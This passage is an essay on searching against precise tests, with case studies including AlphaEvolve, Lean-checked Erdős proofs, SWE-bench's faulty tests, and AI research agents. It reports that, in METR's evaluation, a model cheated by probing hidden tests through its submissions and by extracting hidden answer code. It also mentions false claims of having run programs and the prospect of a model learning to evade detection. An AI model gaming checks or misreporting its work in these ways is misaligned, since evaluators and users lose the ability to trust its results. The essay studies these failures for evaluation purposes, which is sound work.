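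A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 hardly needs a 3-SAT solver. An ordinary computer can draw 100,000 candidates, have the judge score them, and pick one of the best 1,000 at random. The solver becomes useful when *q* is so small that ordinary sampling would almost never find a good enough candidate. If *q* were 2<sup>−60</sup>, a program could add random conditions to the formula, as in Stockmeyer's method for approximate counting, and use the solver to pick a high-scoring candidate nearly at random. The bound would then be 2<sup>60</sup> times the baseline, so the owner would again have to trust the judge.

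## What present AI systems show about searching against a written test

Nobody has a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, but developers already run large searches against written tests, using language models to propose candidates. The results bear on two claims from the 2011 thread *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?* The first is that a powerful search helps only with precisely defined questions, and the second is that a machine can become generally capable without anyone defining intelligence.

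### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeating a short loop:

1. The user writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies a function that gives any version one or more scores. The starting program can be very poor as long as it runs.
2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with other good programs and their scores.
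3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. A computer applies the changes, runs the scoring function, and stores the new program with its scores.

The system's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers (matrices). The textbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. People can apply such methods to larger matrices by treating blocks of numbers as single entries. When this is repeated for ten levels, on matrices about a million numbers wide, the new method needs about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

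This problem has an exact test. A method with 48 multiplications corresponds to a list of 2,304 numbers, and a computer can check it by multiplying out the terms and comparing 4,096 results with the correct values. Finding a correct list is much harder, because even if each number could take only 25 values, there would be about 10<sup>3,221</sup> candidates. AlphaEvolve evolved programs to search for the list rather than searching for it directly. Because such programs tend to return slightly wrong numbers, the scoring function rounded each one to a whole or half number before checking the list.

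Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends the system especially for NP-complete and NP-hard problems.

Other tests were less exact. Google wanted a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in its data centres. The scoring function simulated each candidate rule on records of past workloads. A rule could have scored well by exploiting quirks of those records, so the engineers tried the best-scoring rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured its effect again after introducing it. It recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have gone unused. When AlphaEvolve rewrote code for running a language model, the test compared each version with the original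 on random inputs. Such a test can miss an error that occurs only on rare inputs, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. This requirement excludes experiments that people have to carry out by hand, such as a chemist's test of a compound in a dish. The system can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to program, such as the simplicity of a solution, but its developers did not optimise it for this use.

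Even when an evaluator can be written, writing it can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked with AlphaEvolve for many months to discover the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Many of these requirements became clear only after the experts had seen early results, so they had to run the search before they could write a precise test. This resembles Simon's account of the architect, whose client acquires criteria as the design develops.

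### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This gives a search for proofs an exact test, although someone still has to translate the question into Lean. The research institute Epoch AI used such a test to compare AI models on 68 open problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered important and difficult.

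Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a program called Comparator, which takes a trusted statement of the problem and the model's proof. It accepts the proof only if it proves exactly that statement (or its negation) and uses only permitted axioms. The second condition prevents a model from adding the conjecture as an axiom. But Comparator cannot determine whether the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Translations already existed for 50 of the 68 statements. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom checked those 18 translations.

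Five models had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one of them by finding a counterexample in 15 hours for $218. The other models solved none. So an exact test did not make the problems easy. But every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget, so these attempts do not show that the problems were beyond the models. Epoch later gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, and it solved three more problems. The successful attempt at one of these cost $363, slightly above the original limit, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

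The test also requires more of a proof than a mathematician would. In an earlier case, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős in an 18-page proof that used a deep known theorem. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library did not yet contain that theorem. A model may therefore find a correct argument but be unable to write it in a form the checker accepts within its budget.

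On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

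Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but worried about the rest of the unchecked proofs. If he is right, a model can often produce a correct proof without a mechanical test, but people then have to find out which proofs are correct.

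The release also led to progress on Bloom's list. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's manuscripts. The score under Epoch's fixed budget is still two, which shows that a score obtained under one set of limits can soon understate what AI systems can do.

Mathematicians want results to be important as well as correct. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had invented some of the questions it answered, because they could not imagine anyone at OpenAI asking those questions. Lean can check the answer to an unimportant question as easily as the answer to an important one. Bloom judged importance when he chose the problems, and nobody has turned that judgement into a program.

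The proof a computer checks can differ from the one people read. In September, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the two did not match. Hansen believes the Lean proof does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. In that case, the check supports the theorem but not the argument in the paper.

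The same article reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and that experts were still working out what the result meant. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed *δ* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>*δn*</sup> steps on some formulas with *n* variables. If it is false, there are algorithms that need only about 2<sup>*δn*</sup> steps for any *δ* above zero we choose, however small. With *δ* = 0.001, a formula with 100,000 variables could still take 2<sup>100</sup> steps. A correct disproof would therefore not provide the fast solver that the 2011 thread imagined, or prove that P = NP.

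### Tests that reject good answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and writes a change to the code. The change counts as a solution if it passes tests that the model does not see. These tests are exact in the sense that a computer can run them and get a definite result. For a while, developers widely used the scores to compare models.

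In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 programming problems that its models had often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a model could pass by using memorized details that it could not have worked out from the description.

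The 82 problems make up about 16% of the full set. A model that solved all 500 correctly could therefore score as low as 84% if it never guessed the hidden requirements. We can't apply the 59.4% figure to the whole set, because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that models did badly on, and those are more likely to have faulty tests.

The fault appeared as repeated failure on the same problems. A tester who sees this should read the rejected answers before concluding that the problems are hard. The tester can also ask several competent people to solve the problem independently, using only the description, and check whether the test accepts all their solutions. To detect memorised answers, the tester can change details that should not matter, or use problems that appeared after the model's training ended.

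### Tests that accept bad answers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered the opposite problem. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test or used a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

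| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. In a simplified case, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below 32 hours under the first rule and above it under the other two. METR's test contains few very long tasks, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative ones.

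None of the three figures shows how well Sol would have done if it had tried to solve every task honestly. Counting cheating as failure may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures its ability to find faults in tests as well as to write software. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied partly on other test results and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

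METR could detect this fault only by examining how Sol had obtained its passes, because the scores alone would have looked excellent. Testers should therefore check the records of successful attempts, especially unexpected ones, for any access to the scoring program or hidden answers. It also helps to calculate the result under several rules for doubtful cases, as METR did. If the results differ greatly, the tasks need repair before a more precise formula can help. A later model that appears to cheat less often would not necessarily be more honest, and METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

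With a powerful solver, wrongly accepting a bad answer is usually worse than wrongly rejecting a good one. If a million programs solve a problem and the test rejects 90% of them, 100,000 remain for the solver to find. But if the test accepts even one program that cheats, the solver may return it. Requiring the program to be short may make this more likely, because copying a hidden answer can take less code than computing it. As a test for such a search, SWE-bench Verified would have been frustrating because it rejects some good answers, while METR's tasks without the check for cheating would have been misleading because they accept some bad ones.

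### Research without an agreed test

Many research tasks have no test that everyone accepts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

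Two cases are too few to estimate how often AI research would satisfy experts, and people who have already answered a question may also prefer their own approach. Still, the agents succeeded at the part of the work that gives frequent, definite feedback, such as whether a program runs or an experiment finishes. This feedback doesn't show whether an experiment answers the research question or whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The agents had to judge that themselves, and the authors disagreed with their judgments.

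In August 2026, Anthropic reported a more successful case, in which its automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. Each agent worked to reduce a failure that someone had already identified, so the agents didn't have to decide what would count as a worthwhile discovery.

To make such a goal measurable, a tester needs a way to recognise the failure, a set of situations in which it can occur, and its frequency before the change. Suppose a model sometimes claims to have run a program when it hasn't. A tester can give it 1,000 tasks and compare its claims with a record of what it ran. If false claims fall from 300 to 30, the change has mitigated the failure in those tasks. But a model could also achieve this by never mentioning whether it had run anything, or by refusing to write programs. The tester therefore also needs to measure how useful the model remains, and to test it on new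 tasks that the automated researchers have not seen.

The two studies used different tasks, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference in success came from the tests. Their results are consistent with AI agents doing better when people have stated the goal in measurable terms. Research often includes working out how to state the goal that way, and in Anthropic's case people had done some of that work before the search began.

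### General ability from narrow objectives

The training of language models is the best evidence for the second claim, that general ability requires no definition of intelligence. Developers first train a model to predict text, which they divide into tokens (words or parts of words). For a text with *N* tokens *x*<sub>1</sub> … *x*<sub>*N*</sub>, the training program tries to minimise the loss

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub> … *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

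Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is the average number of bits needed to record each token, as in the earlier example of share prices. The program repeatedly makes small changes to the model's adjustable numbers that reduce the loss.

Developers then train the model on tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds that succeed more likely. Developers also use people's judgements, through the reward models described in the previous section. None of these objectives contains a definition of intelligence, yet the resulting models can translate, write software, prove theorems and, as the ARC scores show, learn unfamiliar games.

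Predicting text can require many abilities because text covers many subjects. Being able to multiply helps to predict what follows "83 times 97 is", and working out who committed the murder helps to predict the last chapter of a detective story. This supports the participant in the 2011 thread who thought a definition of intelligence was unnecessary, at least for building something useful.

But developers also guided the search themselves. They selected the texts, wrote the checks, tried out the resulting models, and abandoned methods that gave disappointing results. They based these decisions on benchmarks and their own impressions, so an informal idea of ability influenced the search though it was not part of the loss function. As with the Wright brothers' aircraft, success with this guidance is weaker evidence that a solver left alone with one narrow objective would get the same result.

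Predicting text is also different from answering truthfully. If a pupil who always multiplies badly has written "7 × 8 =", a good predictor assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. Later training can make the model prefer correct answers, but only where the developers have a way to check the answers or a reliable judge.

A low average loss is weak evidence of how a model behaves in rare situations. Suppose one kind of token occurs once in a million, and a model predicts it so badly that each occurrence adds 100 bits to the total loss. This raises the average by only 0.0001 bits per token. Two models can therefore have almost the same average loss but behave very differently in a situation that rarely appears in the text, including one that gives them an opportunity to do serious damage.

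Knowing exactly what the training program maximised also doesn't tell us what the trained model will try to achieve. A model that tries to solve the task and one that tries to pass the check earn the same reward unless faults in the check make cheating possible. Sol's behaviour in METR's tests resembles that of the second model, but it does not prove that Sol generally aims to pass checks, because METR believes that the prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat.

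A 3-SAT solver given the same objectives might find a different kind of program. Ordinary training starts from a particular neural network design and improves it in small steps, which makes some solutions much easier to reach than others. The solver could return any program within the size limit whose loss was low enough. With enough data, the Occam bound would apply to the program's predictions of new text from the same sources, but not to its behaviour when someone used it to act in the world. Experience with today's language models would be a poor guide to that behaviour, because those models were found by training.
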